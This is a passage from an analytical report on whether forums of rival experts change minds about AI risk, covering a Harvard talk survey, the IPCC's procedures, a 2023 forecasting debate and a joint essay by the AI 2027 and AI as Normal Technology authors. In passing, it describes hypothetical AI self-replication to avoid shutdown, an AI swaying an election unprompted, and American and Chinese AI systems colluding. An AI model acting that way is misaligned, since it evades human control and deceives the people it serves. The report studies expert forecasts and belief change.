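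That design has weaknesses too. About 41% of the Americans invited took part, while 61% of the comparison group completed the second survey, so the participants may have been unusually interested in the subject. In the United States, the forum had a significant effect on only four of the 38 proposals, and about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the forum had no effect. The results also can't show whether people learned from opponents, allies or the briefing materials. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a similar exercise from October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and a comparison group of 273. A comparison group is harder to find for a panel of eminent experts, because few similar people are outside it.

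### A before-and-after study at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

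About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. They also rated their confidence and said whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. After the event, they reported how much they had previously heard about the subject.

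The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none moved up and two moved down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as the idea that training on human data makes language models easier to align with human values. But two people are very weak evidence of a trend, since both would have moved down a quarter of the time if each had been equally likely to move up or down.

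The study had no control group. This matters less than it would for a year-long panel, because outside events are unlikely to change many minds in an hour. But a control group that heard an unrelated talk could have shown how much people's answers change just because they answer twice. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and people Soares failed to persuade may have been more likely to leave early. Kestin and Soares take the audience's increased confidence as a sign that beliefs really changed, but people swayed by a speaker's skill would probably report more confidence too. They did not survey people again later, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted.

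Even if the changes lasted, the event was a poor test of learning between coalitions. The audience had chosen to attend, and its median estimate was already around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The survey also didn't record which coalition, if any, people belonged to, so it can't show whether Soares persuaded any of his rivals.

### Four questions for each case

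The cases that follow vary widely in how much evidence they offer, so it helps to ask the same questions of each:

1. Were rivals present? People who had disagreed about the forum's subject must have actually attended and discussed it. Organisers can rule out learning between rivals simply by whom they invite.
2. Did professional norms govern? Signs of this include organisers choosing members for their expertise, members having to support claims with evidence, and outside experts reviewing drafts.
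3. How intense was the conflict? The evidence should come from outside the forum, such as what the camps had written about each other beforehand.
4. Were beliefs measured before and after? The best evidence comes from the same people answering the same questions privately before the forum, just after it and months later, alongside a comparison group. Individual writings are weaker evidence, and a joint statement on its own is weaker still.

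## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a precedent

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988, assesses research on climate change and now has 195 member countries. It inspired the UN's scientific panel on AI. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, should also copy parts of the IPCC, and notes that climate scientists too disagreed vehemently before sustained effort brought them to a consensus. If some of those scientists changed their minds because of opponents they met through the IPCC, it would be the best precedent for learning between rivals on AI. But a consensus can also form because the evidence improves or because the people who disagree stay away.

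### How the panel produces an assessment

Every five to seven years, the panel publishes reports from three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (mainly cutting emissions). Under the IPCC's procedures, as amended in 2013, each report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts and officials draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to go ahead and what the outline should contain. *Governmental Approval*, which draws on De Pryck's observation of the panel's sessions from 2014 to 2022, describes governments fighting over single words even at this stage. Oil-producing countries, for example, have opposed references to "fossil fuel".

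Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the elected officers of each working group choose among them. The officers are supposed to aim for a range of scientific views as well as a balance of regions, gender and experience. The physical science report of the fifth assessment had 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 contributing authors, according to Hicks and Ward's *IPCC report writing process*.

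IPCC authors write a first draft from the published literature, and outside experts review it. Any expert may register as a reviewer, including sceptics. The IPCC (2026) ran the latest such review, for the physical science report of the seventh assessment, from August to October 2026. Governments and experts then comment on a second draft. Review editors, who cannot have written the chapter they oversee, help ensure that the authors take account of the comments. The panel later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses. Authors must also identify opposing views with significant scientific support. The IPCC therefore has strong professional norms by the standards of the forum hypothesis.

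Governments accept the chapters as a whole, but they approve the summary for policymakers line by line, in a session that usually lasts a week. The authors sit on a podium and respond to proposed changes. If a few delegations still object to a sentence, they meet the authors in an informal "huddle". If many do, the sentence goes to a contact group with two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who must stay neutral. During the session, these chairs are policy brokers in the framework's sense. If no wording satisfies everyone, the panel may record the disagreement or delete the sentence. De Pryck writes that changing a statement without the authors' consent would expose the panel to severe criticism, though authors also come under pressure to compromise.

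### The language of confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors have to express uncertainty in standard terms. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales, confidence and likelihood. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. It depends on the evidence, which authors rate as limited, medium or robust, and on the degree of agreement, which they rate as low, medium or high. Authors use likelihood for findings they can express as a probability.

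| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

These ranges make it easier for people who disagree to accept the same sentence. An author who gives an outcome a 70% chance and one who gives it 99% can both accept "likely". The wording therefore reveals little about what any one author believes. *Confident, likely, or both* also notes criticism that the fifth assessment used the terms inconsistently, and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear.

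Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggested that each author write down an individual judgment before the discussion, and that teams notice when views shift and leave time to review the change. These steps come close to the before-and-after measurement that a test of learning needs. However, they were only suggestions for improving the reports, so Mastrandrea and colleagues didn't ask teams to publish the individual judgments.

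### Sceptics inside and outside the panel

Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a prominent climate sceptic, was a lead author of the third assessment, published in 2001. The Energy and Climate Change Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014) records his account of the experience at a British parliamentary hearing. He said he had felt no political pressure, and that any pressure had been to hold back criticism of climate models. He and his co-authors had agreed to say nothing overtly false. Such an agreement allows rivals to share a text without either persuading the other. He also said that he had travelled around the world two or three times to work on about four pages, and that he had never taken part again.

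His time on the panel doesn't seem to have changed his position on policy. Carbon Brief's *A disservice to the scientific method* (2012) covers a talk he gave at an event organised by a campaign to repeal Britain's Climate Change Act. At the 2014 hearing, he said it was entirely possible that there was no problem.

Other testimony at the hearing suggests that some critics had moved. Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist who had worked on several of the panel's reports, said that in the 1990s some people's predictions had differed from the panel's by a factor of ten. By 2014, critics' projections mostly fell at the bottom of the panel's range. Brian Hoskins, a climate scientist at Imperial College London, had found that the sceptics he spoke to now generally agreed on the science and disagreed about what to do. Nicholas Lewis, a critic of the panel, told the committee that its projections were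 centred about 60% too high, but he accepted that they were within the range of possibilities. The panel had shifted as well. Allen had been in the group that decided to lower the bottom of its range for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

This looks like the pattern the framework predicts. The two sides had come closer on a secondary belief, how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but remained far apart on a policy core belief, whether warming is a serious problem. Lindzen agreed that people have some effect on the climate, but thought this gave no indication of whether there was a problem. Allen had calculated that emissions would need to fall by 1.4% a year even if the low end of the range was right, and by over 2% if the high end was.

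Whether the panel caused the convergence is much less clear. Allen and Hoskins had both worked for the panel, and they were recalling the critics' views, not measuring them. Some of the most extreme critics may simply have stopped making projections. Others could have been persuaded by the many more years of temperature records that followed the 1990s, which they could read without talking to any of the panel's authors.

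### Disputes that ended in compromise

Some of the panel's best-documented disputes ended in a text that both sides could accept, with little sign that either had changed its mind. *Controversies (2022)* describes a 1995 dispute over a chapter on the costs of climate change. The economists who wrote it valued lives in developed nations 15 times as highly as lives in developing ones, because they were measuring what people would pay to reduce their risk of death, which depends on income. Delegates from developing countries were outraged and wanted the chapter rewritten or removed, but the economists refused. A few months later, governments left the chapter intact and approved a summary stating that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives.

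A dispute over forests was more openly political. The United States, Canada and Japan wanted to let countries count carbon absorbed by forests towards their emission targets. The European Union and most environmental groups saw this as an obstacle to cutting fossil fuels. Governments asked the panel for a special report, which appeared in 2000 but didn't settle the dispute. The European Union compromised only after the United States had withdrawn from the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set the targets, and it did so to save the treaty. This compromise was strategic, although the panel's report probably made it easier by treating forest carbon as scientifically sound.

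In 2014, governments and authors clashed over the summary of the mitigation report. Several governments objected to a graph of emissions by countries' income group and a paragraph on how effective the Kyoto Protocol had been, because both could affect the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Authors complained afterwards that the summary had become one by policymakers instead of for them. Governments also nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from that year's synthesis report. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalled that delegates became more cooperative once the authors threatened to resign, which is evidence of the authors' bargaining power rather than of a change in anyone's beliefs.

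### What authors believe

The panel doesn't assign probabilities to its emission scenarios, but Wynes, Davis and colleagues asked 211 of its authors for their own views in *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (2024). About 86% expected more than 2°C of warming by 2100, according to the Coast Reporter article *New survey of IPCC authors reveals doubt and hope*. A few thought that staying below 2°C was still likely, while others expected more than 3°C. The researchers found only weak evidence that authors who work on solutions were more optimistic than those who work on vulnerability and adaptation. They took this as a sign that researchers aren't working in isolation, though it could equally mean that the fields never differed much.

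Authors also tended to assume that their colleagues agreed with them, and those with extreme views thought they were closer to the average than they were. This is a little surprising among members of the same large collaboration, though many of them may never have met, and they had not assessed these probabilities together.

Interview studies have had other aims. Day and Meadows (2026), in *The Reality of IPCC Authors in the 6th Assessment Cycle*, asked what skills authors need and found that one is the ability to integrate diverse perspectives. An author may do this well in a chapter without changing her own view. *A model at its limits* (2025) examined how authors see the panel's identity and authority.

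### Did the panel change its rivals or inform governments?

The panel seems to have done more to consolidate one coalition's views and inform governments, which then acted as brokers, than to change its rivals' secondary beliefs. Organised opponents seem to have stayed outside. Lindzen served once and left, and the critics whose projections moved closer to the panel's may have had little involvement in it. The reports also fed into the negotiations over Kyoto and Paris, as we would expect if governments acted as brokers. However, the narrower range of projections and the decision to lower the bound on climate sensitivity are consistent with the panel having changed some of its rivals' beliefs.

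But some governments acted as opponents inside the panel rather than as brokers. De Pryck cites accounts of Saudi Arabia and the United States using the panel's early sessions to stress the remaining uncertainties and so delay action. A government can also approve a summary without believing it. In 2018, the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, then stated for the record that it was not endorsing all the findings. Later that year, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a UN decision to "welcome" the report.

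The panel learned from its opponents about procedure. Sceptics accused it of making unauthorised changes to the second assessment's chapter on human influence on the climate after governments had approved the report. The accusation was unfounded, but it exposed unclear rules on peer review, and the panel responded by creating the role of review editor.

### The main criticisms

Critics often say that the search for consensus makes the reports too cautious. Bommasani explains that authors find it easiest to agree on expected outcomes with numerical estimates, so they may play down extreme possibilities that policymakers also need to know about. Mastrandrea and colleagues encouraged authors to report unlikely outcomes with large impacts, but a team may still disagree on what to say about them.

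Others object to political influence on the summaries, because governments may add caveats and vague language until a statement means very little. Peter Stott of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, told the 2014 hearing that delegates had to argue from the science, that scientists had the final word, and that every statement could be traced back to the full report. De Pryck agrees that most government comments make the text clearer. Lindzen answered that omissions can mislead as much as false statements. Stott's reply doesn't address this, because tracing a summary's statements back to the full report can't reveal what the summary leaves out.

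The panel's most damaging mistake was a false claim in the fourth assessment about how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting, which became news in early 2010. The UN and the panel asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review how the panel worked, and the council published its report that August. Hoskins later conceded the council's finding that the panel had been too slow and defensive about the error. Governments adopted revised procedures in November 2011, according to the IPCC's decisions from that session, and the rules now include a protocol for correcting errors. The 2010 guidance on uncertainty also took up some of the council's recommendations.

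### What carries over to AI

An AI panel could copy much of the IPCC's procedure, including choosing authors with a range of views, publishing review comments with the responses, and requiring authors to describe opposing positions. Rating evidence and agreement separately would be especially useful, because readers could then tell questions that experts dispute from questions that few have studied. Asking authors for their private judgments before they meet would take little effort, and publishing those judgments anonymously would give researchers data that they lack for climate.

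The conditions that helped climate scientists agree are harder to reproduce for AI. The climate is a physical system that changes slowly and doesn't react to what scientists publish about it, whereas AI developers and users do react. Climate researchers also have decades of shared data. Hoskins described thousands of scientists analysing a common bank of results from the world's modelling centres. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI experts have not even agreed on methods for estimating risk. Bommasani adds that AI experts disagree most about the extreme risks, which a consensus process tends to play down.

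Unlike climate science, AI research is led by companies, which build the most advanced systems and hold much of the evidence about them. Bommasani notes that outsiders still know very little about what people use these systems for. An AI panel would need either company researchers among its authors, with the conflicts of interest that brings, or some way to make companies share what they know.

The panel's pace is also a problem. Even for climate, Allen told the 2014 hearing, he would prefer annual assessments with special reports to a six-year cycle. The current cycle began in July 2023, and its synthesis report is due by late 2029. Governments have argued repeatedly over the timetable, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that they had again failed to agree on it. An AI assessment on that schedule would be badly out of date by the time governments approved it.

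## An eight-week debate between sceptics and worried experts in 2023

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people with opposing views on AI to debate whether it would cause an existential catastrophe. Each participant estimated the probability at the start and again at the end, which makes the project the most direct measurement so far of whether people who disagree about AI catastrophe change each other's minds.

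### The tournament behind the debate

The project grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 experts and superforecasters spent four months on questions about threats to humanity. They earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The experts and superforecasters did not persuade each other much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

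Some readers doubted that the tournament had given participants a fair chance to persuade each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while discussing a dozen other questions. One participant wrote that discussion within teams had tailed off, and another wrote that he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

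The Institute designed the 2023 project partly to check these criticisms. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) call the project an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Opponents in an adversarial collaboration show they can describe each other's views fairly, and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change each side's mind.

### Who took part and what they did

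The 11 sceptics came from the tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had argued well for that estimate. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the Institute expected each of them to put the chance above 10%. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and then through a wider search. The Institute looked for collaborative people on both sides, so the debate was probably friendlier than one between randomly chosen opponents.

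The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might change them. The Institute's staff moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in a few times when they became combative. Sceptics were also asked to read a series of essays on AI risk, and most attended three question sessions with experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. If people mainly needed more exposure to the other side's arguments, the sceptics should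 have changed their views more.

### How far the two groups converged

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. This is either a little convergence or a fair amount, depending on how we measure it. The simplest way is to subtract one percentage from the other, but we can also convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and subtract those.

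| Measure | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability before | 0.10% | 25% | 24.90 points |
| Median probability after | 0.12% | 20% | 19.88 points |
| Log-odds before | −6.907 | −1.099 | 5.808 |
| Log-odds after | −6.724 | −1.386 | 5.338 |

The gap narrowed by about 20% in percentage points but only about 8% in log-odds. The sceptics' move from 0.10% to 0.12% accounts for less than 1% of the narrowing in percentage points but almost 40% in log-odds, because a doubling of the odds is equally large in log-odds at any starting probability. For example, going from 0.1% to 0.2% is about as large a change in log-odds as going from 20% to 33%.

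Log-odds measure learning better than percentage points do, because under Bayes' rule two people who agree on how strongly a piece of evidence favours one answer should shift their log-odds by the same amount, however far apart they started. Percentage points are more useful to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, because the expected harm is proportional to the probability.

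The medians also don't show all of the movement. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, a sixth did so only to correct a typing error, and four lowered theirs. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so by that measure they moved away from the concerned group. The concerned group moved more consistently, with six people lowering their forecasts and nobody raising them.

Five of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave reasons, and these make it doubtful that the sceptics caused the changes. Three said they had become more hopeful because politicians and the public were paying much more attention to AI after the recent release of GPT-4. One of them cut their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason, and this was the closest the project came to a change in a policy core belief. A fourth participant had a better understanding of how often other species died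 out after humans arose, and a fifth had come to put more weight on AI taking over without causing an existential catastrophe. The sceptics could have prompted these last two changes, but that leaves at most a few cases of cross-coalition learning among 22 people. The project had no comparison group of similar people outside the debate, so the effect of the news can't be separated from the effect of the debate.

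### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement, one of which was that the groups had not engaged enough to understand each other. At the end, the researchers asked participants to list the best arguments on both sides. Each group's summary of its opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents wrote themselves. Concerned participants knew, for example, that sceptics thought it very hard to kill every human and distrusted theoretical arguments without real-life examples.

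The sceptics' version of the concerned group's case matched the original well, but not perfectly. A reader who replied to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' version left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own first argument was the reverse, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The omission was important because two people who start from these opposite defaults can accept the same facts and still give very different probabilities.

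Most participants were satisfied with the other group, but one sceptic and three concerned participants were not. Some thought their opponents had misunderstood them. Still, the lack of convergence is hard to blame mainly on ignorance of the other side's case, since people had spent up to 100 hours on it.

### Cruxes and the value of information

Another possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test it, participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on a larger dispute. These questions usually had to be answerable by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Everyone then spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of the most promising questions, and about an hour on each of four.

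A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. Learning that AI had killed thousands of people would alarm almost any sceptic, but a sceptic who is sure it won't happen by 2030 expects to learn little by waiting to see. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore scored each crux by its value of information, which is how much of a person's uncertainty the answer should remove on average. Their published scores correspond to this formula:

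value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

Here p is the person's current probability of catastrophe, q is the probability that the crux comes true, p₁ is the probability of catastrophe if it does, and p₀ is the probability of catastrophe if it doesn't. H measures uncertainty, with H(x) = −x log₁₀ x − (1 − x) log₁₀(1 − x). It is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%.

In their example, an imaginary forecaster, Alice, sees a 20% chance of catastrophe. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her probability of catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. Weighted by their chances, these average 20%, as they must if her beliefs are consistent. Finding out would reduce her uncertainty from 0.2173 to 0.2128 on average, so the value of information is 0.0045. That is only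 about 2% of what she would gain from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, even though she expects to move by 5.6 percentage points on average. The project's other percentages also make the changes of mind behind them sound smaller than they are.

For at least half of the people in each group, the best question was worth at least 5–10% of that maximum, but the two groups had different best questions. Apart from whether people like themselves would change their minds, the concerned group's strongest cruxes included a war between major powers and a solution to the problem of aligning AI with human aims. The sceptics' included new technologies able to cause extinction and an AI deliberately swaying an election without human direction. Six questions had no value for the median member of either group, among them whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether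 the government would require tests before companies release AI systems.

Each group's best crux with a 2030 deadline was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group trusted respected alignment researchers, and the sceptics trusted superforecasters. The median sceptic would not change their own estimate of the risk at all if the alignment researchers halved theirs. In the framework's terms, people were filtering evidence by whose side it came from, although it is also sensible to give more weight to people whose judgment has seemed good before.

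### The crux that should narrow the gap

The most promising question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. This question was the most convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

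Rosenberg and colleagues call the pair in the middle of the ranking Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR finds these abilities, Yael's estimate will rise to 30.5% and Blake's will hardly change, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it doesn't, Yael's estimate will fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Blake put the chance of the finding at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which the method combines into about 22%. Weighting the two outcomes by this probability, the gap should narrow by roughly one point, or 5%.

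That 5% depends on giving some weight to Blake's forecast. The expected gap doesn't change under Yael's own probabilities, because someone with consistent beliefs can't expect to become less worried on average. The question narrows the expected gap only because a sceptic thinks good news is more likely than Yael does. Most of the expected convergence comes from worried people becoming less worried if nothing bad turns up, which can't be confirmed until the deadline has passed.

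People may also disagree about whether the crux has come true. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the detailed criteria confusing, and argued that one of them was much harder to meet than the rest and would take a team of human engineers. James, one of the sceptics, objected that a model might barely meet all three conditions and harm no one.

There seems to be no public tally yet of which cruxes have come true. Most have a 2030 deadline and can be settled earlier only if the event happens. One that looks close to coming true is about AI's skill at forecasting. The median concerned participant gave it a 33% chance, and the median sceptic 19%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance.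 A positive answer would do little to settle the argument, since the median participants said it would leave their estimates of AI risk at 26% and 0.2% respectively.

### Longer horizons and different starting points

Disagreements about the distant future explain more of the gap between the two groups than the short-term cruxes do. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

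When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, such as AI halving the population or making most lives miserable, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing. But timing and the possibility of a few survivors in remote places did not explain all of it. The concerned group still gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave 1%.

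The remaining explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants tended to start from the fact that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary interpreted this differently. One pointed out that anyone predicting a break with history has to offer a theory of why it will happen, so the concerned group's reliance on theory may come from the position it was defending rather than from a general preference for theoretical arguments. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against its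 argument. This reply would be more convincing if those records covered comparable questions, but most evidence of superforecasters' skill comes from geopolitical questions that look no more than two years ahead.

### What happened to the forecasts afterwards

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that both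 groups also underestimated progress over a later 18-month period, superforecasters by more than experts.

The early results don't favour either side's view of catastrophe, though a concerned participant might take this finding as a reason for sceptics to defer. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts had been even more optimistic about green technology than the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been and how much risk they saw by 2100. The early results do count against using a low forecast of AI progress as a reason to dismiss the danger.

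The regular surveys mentioned earlier, in which people changed their minds without a forum, come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel is due to run for three years, according to the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Its average forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040 also show experts and superforecasters converging. Experts were 0.36 points above superforecasters on the ten-point scale in mid-2025 but only 0.17 points above them nine months later, mostly because superforecasters changed their forecasts. By spring 2026, the Institute reported, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts expected.

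Nobody had organised a debate between these groups, so the most likely cause is that they were all watching AI improve. They may still disagree about the risk of catastrophe, which is a separate question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from mid-2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%. These forecasts can't show a change because the panel was answering the question for the first time, but superforecasters evidently don't dismiss AI's dangers in general.

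Experts on this panel were also much less worried than the concerned group of 2023. They put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The concerned group that the Institute recruited therefore represents the catastrophic-risk camp much better than it represents AI experts as a whole.

### How well the debate tests the framework

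The debate had strong professional norms. Participants had to explain their forecasts, state their opponents' case and attach numbers to their claims, and moderators kept the discussion civil. Conflict was mild, though the only evidence comes from inside the project. Prestige, the other half of the forum hypothesis, was weaker. The Institute paid people by the hour, and nobody had to attend to maintain their professional standing.

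The greater problem is that the sceptics were not an advocacy coalition. Superforecasters share a method and a good record, but they don't coordinate to influence policy, unlike campaigners or the public advocates of rival views who later wrote a joint essay on AI's future. Some of the sceptics may not have disagreed with the worried experts about policy. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. The Institute recruited people by their forecasts, so it had no particular reason to include accelerationists or members of the AI ethics camp, who would have disagreed about much more than the size of the risk.

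There was also little reason to expect participants to change their minds on the main question. The sorting of belief tiers suggested that the probability of catastrophe is close to a policy core belief, so the framework predicts roughly what happened. The short two-month period and the lack of almost any new data to examine together could also explain it. Scientists in adversarial collaborations often get new data by running studies with their opponents. Even so, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of its participants said they had updated their beliefs, while 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

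A better test would be whether narrower beliefs moved more than the main one. The project wasn't designed to measure this, but participants forecast the METR question twice, first in ten minutes and later, with slightly different wording, in an hour. The concerned group's median fell from 40% to 25%, while the sceptics' stayed at 1%. In log-odds, the gap narrowed by about 17%, twice as much as on the main question. The extra time or new wording could explain the difference just as well as the sceptics' arguments could. Still, the difference is in the direction the framework predicts, and organisers of a future debate could easily check it by asking every crux question at the beginning and end.

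## The joint essay by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* each set out a theory of where AI is heading, and each group of writers wants policymakers to act on its theory. This brings the two groups close to being rivals in the framework's sense, unlike most of the sceptics in the 2023 debate. In November 2025 they published a joint essay setting out eleven points on which they agreed.

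### Two opposed forecasts

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. Its authors include Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) recount in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In the worst branch, American and Chinese AI systems meant to defend against each other make a deal with each other instead. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median dates for AI that matches top human experts were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland and Larsen.

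The Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology* two weeks later. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet. In their view, AI does good or harm when people deploy it rather than when companies develop it, and deployment is slow because users, organisations and laws have to adapt. For example, they found that tools for predicting things like criminal risk mostly still use decades-old statistical methods. They gave no date for anything more dramatic, but Kokotajlo's group guessed from the paper's historical analogies that Narayanan and Kapoor had a delay of 50 to 100 years in mind.

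### The workshop and the essay

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automating AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes the disagreement the workshop addressed. Some observers expect AI to take over AI research and accelerate it rapidly, while others see AI as one more software tool for researchers.

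Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, all attended. Over two days, they looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. In a role close to that of a policy broker, Carlini then brought the two groups together and wrote a first draft, based on conversations there and elsewhere. The others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views, according to a note in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

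The groups were already on good terms. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses but calls the pair "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan called this reply a good-faith effort that mostly talked past them. They preferred moderated conversations and had done eight to ten in a year. The conflict was therefore moderate at most, with large disagreements but little hostility, and the framework predicts that rivals will learn under these conditions.

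### What they agreed on

Several of the shared forecasts depend on the definition of "strong AGI", by which the authors meant AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that it would stop being one if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that their theory would have failed in that case. Because these statements are conditional, neither side had to change its mind about how likely strong AGI was.

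The other forecasts came with reservations on both sides.

| Shared forecast | Reservation of the *AI 2027* authors | Reservation of Kapoor and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| AI will match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks within a few years | Some benchmarks are important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research | High scores don't mean AI can do the job, and people will outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
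| AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, such as booking a flight | Developers will probably fix this within ten years | It will probably take much longer |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | They agreed "only barely" | They don't expect it any time soon |
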